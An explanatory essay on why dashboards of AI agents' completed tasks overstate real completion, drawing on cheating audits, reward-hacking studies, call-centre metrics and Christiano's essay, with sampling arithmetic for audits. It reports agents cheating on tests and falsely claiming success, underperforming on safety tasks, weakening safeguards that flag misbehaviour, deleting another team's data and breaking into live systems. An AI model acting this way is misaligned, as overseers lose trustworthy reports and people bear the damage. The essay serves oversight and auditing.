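An agent's claim that it completed a task is some evidence that it did, because agents that run into errors often report them. The claim is least reliable when the agent has taken a shortcut. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A dashboard that relies on a final question to each agent ("Did you complete the task as instructed?") would therefore miss many cases of cheating.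 The institute looked at what models admitted after cheating, so its test doesn't show how often agents misreport ordinary work.

How strongly a lack of complaints suggests that an AI agent completed a task correctly depends on who uses the result. If the agent breaks a program that engineers run every morning, someone will soon complain. If it summarises ten years of old sales records but leaves out two of those years, perhaps nobody will open the summary, and the dashboard will still count the task as completed.

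### How OpenAI judged its researchers' agents

OpenAI has gone further than most companies in trying to measure whether its agents succeed. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how an "agentic classifier", an AI system, judged whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks OpenAI's researchers gave them. The classifier covered only tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome, meaning evidence of how the work had turned out, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI also estimated how long each task would have taken a person and reported success separately for short and long tasks.

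This combines a model grader with a search for independent evidence, and it should be more reliable than a grader that reads only what the agent wrote. But the success rate then covers only the tasks that left evidence. Suppose researchers give agents 1,000 tasks, the classifier finds a clear outcome for 600, and 276 of those succeeded. The reported rate would be 46 percent. The rate across all 1,000 tasks could be from 27.6 percent, if every task without a clear outcome failed, to 67.6 percent, if every one succeeded. Work such as writing code that has to run probably leaves clearer evidence than advice on which experiment to try next. OpenAI's interviewees criticised the agents' research judgment, so the tasks without a clear outcome may well have gone worse than the rest.

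OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Here a success means that the agents completed the task without human intervention:

| Estimated time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These are also estimates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI used an updated method for the comparison, so some of the September rules may not apply to it.

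Counting only tasks completed without human intervention lowers the figure considerably. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, including assisted successes would have raised the figure from 35 percent to more than 70 percent. Both figures would be legitimate, but a manager deciding whether to leave agents alone overnight needs the lower one, while a researcher deciding whether to use an agent at all might prefer the higher one.

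OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. From August to mid-October, its agents succeeded without help at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If researchers had split their requests evenly between the two, the overall rate would have been 52 percent. If they had then sent three monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would have risen to 65.5 percent without any improvement in the agents. It would take a very large shift in the mix of tasks to explain a success rate that doubles or more in seven months. But the figures can't show how much of the rise since March came from better agents and how much from better choices about when to use them.

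OpenAI makes the agents it is judging and benefits from a high score. But it doesn't seem to count every clean ending as a success, since by its own figures more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks needed help or failed.

For its own research, Anthropic instead measures the share of work that its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent by August 2026. The Rundown AI notes that the measure relies partly on Claude's ratings. If those ratings overstate Claude's contribution, the reported share will be too high. The size of the error could also change with each new version of Claude, which would distort the trend.

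### Checks outside the agent's account

The Information's *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents* describes how some companies use ordinary software to decide whether an agent has done its job. In the address example, a few lines of code could compare each customer's record with the list, and would give the same answer every time, however persuasive the agent's final message was. Sierra's tests of customer service agents, described earlier, compare databases in the same way.

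Mathematics has an especially strict test of whether a task is complete, which is a formal proof that a computer can check step by step. When OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results on 6 October 2026, it included formal versions of many proofs. Manuscripts written for human readers don't provide the same assurance. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. A dashboard that counted finished manuscripts would have included those three until someone found the error.

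An independent check works only if the agents can't alter it. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to an incident report the company published in October. After a change like that, a dashboard could show fewer problems because the software no longer checked for them.

### Tasks passed and tasks solved

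The most direct comparison between recorded and real completion comes from cybersecurity. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 leading models the same 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs to see whether the model had solved the task or cheated.

Under the basic instructions, the models passed an average of 41.5 percent of the tasks. But 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating, so the rate of real solutions was much lower:

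Real completion rate = recorded completion rate × (1 − share of recorded completions that are false)

26.1% = 41.5% × (1 − 0.371)

All but one of the models cheated at least once. For some, the recorded pass rate was as much as five times the real one, so ranking models by recorded rate could put a model above another that had solved more tasks. For example, if a model passes 50 percent of its tasks but four in five of those passes are false, it has solved only 10 percent. A dashboard would still rank it above a model that passes 30 percent without cheating.

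The models actually solved 26.1 percent, and some might have solved more if cheating had been impossible. Under the strictest instructions, which explicitly banned cheating and stated the consequences, what Kouremetis calls cheat propensity fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, though eight models still recorded false passes and four cheated more than before.

Earlier audits had found much less cheating. The US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3 percent of logs from the security benchmark Cybench, and another study found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. The NIST figure is a share of all logs, including failed runs, so it isn't directly comparable with 37.1 percent of passes. Different models and conditions may explain some of the remaining gap. Even so, anyone relying on the earlier figures would have thought that false completions hardly mattered.

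The 37.1 percent figure is not a good guide to office work. The tasks behind it each have a single hidden answer, and a model passes if it obtains that answer by any means. A request to reconcile a year of accounts has no such answer to find, although an agent may find other ways to make the result look right.

### From 0.8 to 62.8 percent

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, looked at a wider range of work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat "to complete ordinary tasks". Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and calculated the share of runs in which each model cheated. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

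| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5's plausible range is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, which nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. The gap between the top and bottom scores is far too large to be chance. Scores also vary widely within companies. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, and an older Anthropic model cheated more than three times as often as its successor. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

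The score is an average over scenarios, so it can hide very uneven behaviour. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent. It would look safe, but it would be a serious problem for a company whose work resembled that scenario.

A cheating rate also differs from a rate of false completions. Gray Swan counts as cheating runs in which the agent interferes with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space on storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The space was free, so a dashboard would have shown a finished task, and even an independent check of the free space would have passed. Only the other team would have noticed, perhaps days later,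 and their complaint might never have been added to the task's record.

If a company replaces one model with another, its completion rate could therefore hold steady or rise while the number of properly completed tasks falls. The dashboard would show the drop only if some check separated properly completed tasks from the others counted as complete.

### When agents see one another's work

Many companies now run agents in teams that share messages and files. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with six leading models and 20,111 agents, on how this affects cheating, which means passing an automated check without doing the task properly.

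Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when agents had no teammates' work to look at, 33 percent cheated. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem, even when the new record was empty. Seventy percent did so, compared with 32 percent of agents whose earlier record had also been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

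Vaid controlled what the agents saw in these experiments, so the percentages aren't estimates for a typical company. If false completions cluster, though, a company checking its dashboard would have to sample tasks from many teams. A reviewer who checked 50 finished tasks from one team might find almost no false completions and miss another team where nearly half are false. One team would give a reasonable idea of the total if false completions were scattered at random. Recording a cheat as a failed task also corrects only that entry, because other agents may already have read it.

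### Worse work without a false claim

An agent can also do less than it is capable of without claiming to have finished. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model underperforms on safety research tasks.

A completion rate alone would not show that an agent is completing fewer tasks of one kind than it usually would. Suppose an agent completes 40 percent of a set of safety tasks and 60 percent of equally hard tasks of another kind. A manager who saw only the 40 percent figure, though it is accurate, would probably conclude that the safety tasks were hard. She would need the comparison to see that the agent completed a third fewer of them than it would have at its usual rate.

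An agent that openly refused the safety tasks would be easier to deal with, because the dashboard could list refusals separately from failed attempts and the manager could give the work to someone else.

### Complaints from ordinary use

Evidence from everyday work is weaker than evidence from tests, because companies rarely publish what they find when they check their agents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects reports that users have posted in public, mainly on programming and technology forums. It holds 3,607 incidents, which a language model has sorted into overlapping categories:

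| Category | Incidents | Share of all incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Doing more than the user asked | 1,566 | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 622 | 17.2% |
| Reward hacking | 217 | 6.0% |
| Faking a measured result | 87 | 2.4% |
| Tampering with tests | 45 | 1.2% |

Nobody has verified the reports. The shares also don't measure how often agents fail, because the collection has no count of successful tasks. They probably understate false completions compared with other faults, because users notice at once when an agent deletes a folder but have no reason to report a problem if they believe the task is finished.

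A company can estimate its own completion rate by auditing a random sample of finished tasks. Suppose its agents received 10,000 tasks in a month and the dashboard shows 9,000 as finished. Reviewers examine 300 of the 9,000, chosen across all teams, and find that 45, or 15 percent, were not done. The number of completed tasks is then about 7,650, and the completion rate is 76.5 percent, not 90. Given the sample size, and ignoring any clustering, the true rate is probably between 73 and 80 percent. It would also help to check some of the 1,000 recorded failures, since a few of those tasks may have been finished before the program crashed.

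## Where the comparison with call centres holds and where it fails

According to CX Network's *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?*, the containment rate made sense for early phone menus, which were meant to reduce calls to staff, but it now counts callers who hang up unhelped as successes for AI systems. Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation* compares containment with average handle time, the average length of a call. Managers earned bonuses for short calls, so representatives rushed customers and cut off difficult ones.

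Talkdesk, which sells call-centre software, argues that a pass-or-fail measure suited simple chatbots with narrow tasks but hides too much when an AI agent handles several requests in one conversation. If a customer asks for a refund and a new delivery date and gets only the refund, the conversation still counts as one success.

These writers discuss only customer service. An agent that fixes software or updates sales records has no caller, so each part of the comparison needs checking separately.

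### Counting rules that carry over

| Rule | Phone menus and chatbots | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as success | A caller who hangs up counts as contained | A task counts as finished if nobody objects |
| Some failures leave the total | The IRS ignored abandoned chats when it assessed performance | OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain |
| Retries add to the count | A caller who hangs up twice adds two contained calls | An agent that starts again adds more units of work |
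| Every counted item earns a saving | Auditors valued each contained tracking call at the cost of an average call to a representative | Software credits each run with a fixed amount of time |
| An interested party sets the definition | Vendors choose the containment formula | Vendors and their clients choose what a finished task is and what it saves |

The first rule can be even cruder for agents than for phone menus. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined agents that carried out errands in simulated email, shopping and payment apps and then recorded their own result as "success" or "fail". Two of the four agent designs always recorded a success when they finished, regardless of the outcome. The other two sometimes recorded a failure, but they recorded a success in 75.8 percent of the failed runs for which they recorded any result. The models were older, such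 as GPT-4o, so the percentage is out of date. But a company that adopted one of the first two designs would still get a completion rate that counted every finished run as a success, even when the result was wrong.

The comparison is weaker for failures left out of the total. Social Security excluded abandoned calls from its waiting times, which could only make the agency look better because it knew those callers had received no service. But OpenAI omitted tasks with unclear outcomes, which could have raised or lowered its success rate.

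An agent's retries inflate counts of activity, but they needn't inflate its completion rate, because a task that takes five attempts is still one task. The problem returns when a person has to ask again. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a fault, finds that the fix doesn't work, and asks twice more before it does. If the agent reported success each time, the dashboard shows three tasks and three completions for one repaired fault. A call centre makes the same error when it counts one customer's three calls about a late parcel as separate problems.

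Savings estimates carry over most directly. Microsoft publishes a formula for the hours that a conversational AI agent saves:

Hours saved = (references to company documents + weighted sessions without references) × 6 minutes ÷ 60

A session without references counts as 1 if it is resolved and 0.7 if it is escalated or abandoned. In Microsoft's example, an agent handles 10,000 sessions in a month. Half cite two documents each, which gives 10,000 references. Of the rest, 3,000 are resolved and 2,000 are escalated or abandoned, which adds 4,400. The total of 14,400 comes to 1,440 hours, or $103,680 at $72 an hour.

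The 2,000 unsuccessful sessions account for 140 of those hours, worth $10,080. If the agent had resolved all of them, the saving would have risen by only 60 hours, or about 4 percent. If it had cited four documents per session instead of two, the saving would have risen by 1,000 hours, even if the extra documents helped no one. An escalated session deserves some credit if it saved the representative a few questions, but it is harder to see what an abandoned session saved. Peterson and Suhm had avoided this problem two decades earlier by crediting phone menus only for tasks the menus completed.

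Microsoft warns against a "time-savings trap", in which companies claim value from theoretical savings alone. But another of its calculators, described in *Analyze time and cost savings for agents*, has the client enter how long the task would have taken by another method, and uses that figure to calculate the saving for each run. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent guide to the company's products, notes that the tool doesn't determine these amounts itself. A manager who enters 30 minutes for a ten-minute task triples the reported saving.

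### Who notices that a task failed

A caller who gives up on a phone menu knows that her problem is unsolved. The company could find out by asking her, and even if it doesn't, she may act on what she knows. The software blog tianpan.co (2026) describes a support manager who was delighted with a 78 percent deflection rate until colleagues looked at cancellations. Customers who had asked the AI agent about a bill were leaving at 1.7 times the rate of other customers. The blog doesn't name the company, and people with billing problems may have been more likely to leave anyway, but the unhappy customers did at least show up in the cancellation records.

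Someone who delegates a task to an AI agent may not know that the task failed, so she may say in a survey that she is satisfied. Surveys were the cheapest way to check whether phone menus had solved callers' problems, but they are much less useful for checking an AI agent's work.

Advani's main experiment suggests how much it matters whether somebody can see the result. It used 9,876 runs from τ²-bench, a successor to Sierra's τ-bench, in which agents from eight model families handled requests from simulated customers. A run was a "false success" if the agent's last message claimed a completed action but the system's final state was wrong. Only the agent could change the records in the airline and retail tests, while the simulated customer in the phone-company test could also check and change settings on her own phone.

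| Test | Runs that succeeded | Runs that failed | Failures in which the agent claimed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,404 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 3,134 | 895 | 47% |
| Phone company | 3,608 | 442 | 3% |

A dashboard that counted both successful runs and false claims as completions would have been wrong about 11 percent of the time for the airline and 12 percent for the retailer, compared with 0.4 percent for the phone company. Advani cautions that the phone-company test is the only one of its kind in the study, so its other features may explain part of the difference. The result still fits the idea that an agent is less likely to falsely claim a repair when the customer can say that her phone isn't working.

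Google had a similar problem with its own staff. Fateh and Liu (2026), in *The KPIs that actually matter for production AI agents*, describe an agent that drafts corrections to the company's technical documentation. Technical writers checked corrections quickly when they were responsible for fixing an error and the agent assisted. When the agent was fully responsible, people weren't sure who should check its work, and corrections took longer. The team went back to using the agent as an assistant.

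On the other hand, a company has more reason to look for failures by its own AI agents than failures by its phone menu. If a caller can't track her parcel, most of the harm falls on her. If an AI agent enters the wrong price in the company's accounts, the company bears the loss, as Ford did when its automated quality checks disappointed. This helps only if the company connects the loss to the task, which it may not do when the error is found months later.

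### Systems that adapt to the measure

A phone menu stays the same until somebody redesigns it. When call-centre targets changed behaviour, they changed what people did. Canadian traffic teams, for example, blocked calls to keep waits short.

With AI agents, the measure can shape the system directly. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the scoring program accepts work that only looks finished, training makes such work more likely. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists some of the results, such as models playing down problems or "hardcoding" test cases, which means writing a program that returns the answers a test expects without doing the calculation.

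A company can produce the same effect without training anything. If it tries several models and keeps the one with the highest recorded completion rate, it favours models that do good work and also models that falsely report finishing tasks. It repeats this selection each time it replaces a model on the same basis.

The model's adaptability can also help. A developer who finds that a scoring program accepts false completions can correct the program and retrain the model for every client at once, whereas phone menus had to be repaired one company at a time.

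### Christiano's argument about measurable goals

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) is the best-known account of where this could lead. Christiano researches how to get AI systems to do what people intend. The first part of the essay contrasts goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, with the harder-to-measure goals that people care about, such as preventing crime. Organisations already favour the measurable goals. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it can try an enormous number of strategies and keep those that improve the figure.

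One of Christiano's examples closely resembles a containment target. In it, police forces set out to reduce complaints and make people feel safer, at first by policing better and eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Christiano thinks people will overcome such problems "for a while" by noticing them and choosing better measures. He argues that as the systems grow more complex, this work will become too hard for human reasoning, and people will hand it to systems that also pursue something measurable.

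The call-centre record supports the claim that people can fix a bad measure, but it also shows that they may be slow to do so. Auditors, employees and clients found the faults by ordinary means, such as test calls, overtime records and a few hundred transcripts. The record can't be used to test Christiano's prediction that repair eventually becomes too hard, because a person can understand every option in a phone menu.

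In the comments on Christiano's essay, Tobias Baumann objected that people in organisations also pursue what is easy to measure. He asked why powerful AI should make this worse, since a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that machine learning is mostly trying many things and doing more of what works, which favours measurable goals, but he agreed that AI in general need not have this limitation. Zvi Mowshowitz wondered whether the essay was a forecast, since it seemed to describe what was already happening.

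Call centres partly support Baumann, because their figures misled managers long before anyone used machine learning. The US Postal Service used only a simple formula to count lost callers as successes. But this doesn't answer Christiano's point about the number of strategies. A call-centre manager might find two or three ways to raise containment without helping anyone, while training can test thousands of variations without anyone having to think of them first.

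Rohin Shah was more hopeful, and somewhat expected people to solve the problem by default by using AI to improve their own reasoning. Evidence on AI reviewers is mixed so far. Advani gave five language models several sets of instructions for judging whether the τ²-bench agents had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even with the full specification of the task. They tended to believe agents that ended with a confident statement. A much simpler program, trained on which words appeared in the runs, scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Shah's hope therefore looks more reasonable for automated reviewers that learn from known outcomes than for those that only read an agent's account.

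The essay's second part concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves, and phone menus provide no evidence for or against that scenario. Richard Ngo later reread that part looking for concrete examples, found it vague and became less confident in the scenario.

### Quality and intentions

The best argument against relying on the call-centre record is that it doesn't cover the most serious concern about AI agents, which is that one might pursue a goal its developers didn't intend and hide this from them. Call centres misjudged the quality of a service. A phone menu has no aims, so nobody at the Postal Service had to ask whether it was trying to help callers or only appearing to. Studies of containment rates therefore can't show how likely such deception is or how to detect it.

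Counting finished tasks doesn't require knowing the agent's intentions, although the objection is right about those. If an agent reports 200 corrected addresses and 20 are still wrong, the report is false and customers will miss the same letters, whether the agent was careless or deceptive.

Much of the trouble with current agents also seems to involve no hidden plan. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models. Those two models oversold their work, skipped the harder parts of large tasks and claimed to have finished. The researcher calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that it comes from poor scoring of hard-to-check tasks during training, rather than from coherent bad goals or deliberate sabotage. If so, it resembles the behaviour of call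 centre staff who lengthen the menu because containment goes up. These are one person's impressions, mostly from unusually difficult tasks, and the researcher saw about a 70 percent chance that newer models would greatly reduce the problem within a year.

When the researcher asked these models whether they had completed all their instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that most of the models it caught cheating would not admit it. The tests involved different models and different faults, so asking the agent may reveal skipped work more reliably than it reveals cheating.

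A high completion rate, even a verified one, is also poor evidence of good intentions. Christiano points out that a system seeking influence would have reason to perform well in training, because good performance is how it would gain influence. He sees no clear distinction between a measure that has broken down and a system that was never pursuing it. A manager can use audited completion rates to decide whether to give an agent more invoices to process, but not to judge whether it is safe to give the agent control of the payment system.

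The objection also weakens some of the call-centre remedies. Recording whole calls worked because a phone menu plays the same prompts whether or not anyone is recording. An agent might work more carefully when it recognises a test, or tamper with the check. An agent that does neither can still mislead reviewers through its written account of the work. Redwood Research reports that such accounts sometimes convinced AI reviewers that unfinished work was complete, even when the reviewers had been told exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Methods borrowed from call centres may therefore catch a smaller share of failures in agents than they did in phone menus.

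### Work that leaves evidence

One large advantage of agents over phone menus is that their work usually leaves something to inspect. When an agent changes a program, a reviewer can read the change, run the program and see every command the agent used, whereas a phone menu's log records where the caller was in the menu when she hung up.

Salesforce describes a benchmark task that withholds a marketing campaign's identification number, so the agent has to find it before looking up the campaign's returns. The benchmark checks the order in which the agent used its tools as well as the number, so guessing the number correctly isn't enough to pass. Salesforce's standard is that an agent should do everything required, do nothing prohibited, and change nothing outside the task. The agent in Gray Swan's test that freed up storage by deleting another team's file would fail the last condition.

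What people do with an agent's work afterwards can also be evidence of whether it completed the task. Fateh and Liu write that people rarely click a "thumbs down" button but do undo bad work. Google's documentation team therefore tracked how many of the agent's changes people accepted, edited or reversed. This resembles counting repeat calls, except that a reversal refers to one particular change, while a call centre has to guess whether a customer who phones again has the same problem. But a change that nobody looks at won't be reversed, so it counts in the agent's favour.

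Evidence that an agent did some work may also fail to show that it completed the task. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines reports by agents that write software. Of the misleading claims it classifies, 235 (69.3 percent) overstated success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and wrote "Done", but it had put the work in a different place from the one the request was tracking, so it hadn't delivered what the user asked for. In another, an agent assured the user that a program would start normally, although its test had not run the services the program depends on. A dashboard that required passing tests could have counted both tasks as finished.

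Many companies don't inspect the evidence they have. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that many agents run without human review of every task, and that an agent can leave a task incomplete without causing an error message or a delay. Most failures in the runs studied were omissions. A log records only what the agent did, so a reviewer has to know which steps were required to notice that one is missing.

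### An audit of 10,000 completed tasks

The size of a random audit limits what reviewers can learn from it. Suppose a dashboard lists 10,000 tasks as completed, and reviewers check 200 of them at random and find that 24 were not done. They would estimate that 12 percent of the listed tasks, or 1,200, were not done.

The usual 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200) = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points

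The true share of false completions is therefore probably between 7.5 and 16.5 percent. That means 750 to 1,650 of the recorded completions are false and 8,350 to 9,250 are real. This estimate is precise enough to reject the dashboard's figure of 10,000. The Postal Service knew far less about its contained calls.

The estimate isn't precise enough to track small changes in the rate of false completions. If the next month's sample contained 16 false completions, the estimate would fall from 12 to 8 percent, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many reviews. The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every false completion. If they catch only four in five, the 24 they found imply about 30 in the sample, and the estimate rises to 15 percent.

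The sample is much worse at finding rare, serious failures. The table shows the chance that 200 random reviews would include none of them:

| Serious failures among the 10,000 completions | Chance that the sample misses them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 150 | 5% |

If the reviewers found no serious failures, there could still be up to about 150. If there were ten, the reviewers would need to check about 2,600 tasks to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, and on average they would still miss seven.

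This would matter less for most phone menus. A caller who can't find a post office's opening hours loses a few minutes, and the total harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of such calls. Some calls have higher stakes, such as those about a disputed bank charge, but a menu can do little damage beyond the call itself. An agent with access to other systems can do much more. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a case in which agents given tasks that were impossible as configured looked for workarounds and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

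Suppose 1,190 of the 1,200 false completions cost the company $20 each and the other ten cost $50,000 each. Those ten account for 95 percent of the total loss of $523,800. The audit would probably estimate the number of false completions well but miss nearly all of the loss.

A better plan is to check more of the tasks that could do the most harm. If 400 of the 10,000 tasks involved making payments, deleting data or changing who has access to a system, reviewers could check all 400 and a random 200 of the rest. They would find any serious failure among the 400, provided they recognised it. They would probably still miss a serious failure in a task that looked routine, such as freeing up storage space.

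Software can help choose what else to review. For the same number of human reviews, Advani's simple word-based programs and similar ones found four to eight times as many false successes as the best language-model judge. A company shouldn't estimate its overall rate from those reviews, because the software picks suspicious tasks. Half of the flagged tasks could be false completions even if only 12 percent of all tasks were.

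A company can also plant tasks that it knows to be impossible, as *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* does with software that can't be made to run. Reviewers then know that any reported success is false without inspecting the work. This shows how an agent behaves when it can't succeed, but not how many of its ordinary completions are false, because that also depends on how often it fails at ordinary tasks.
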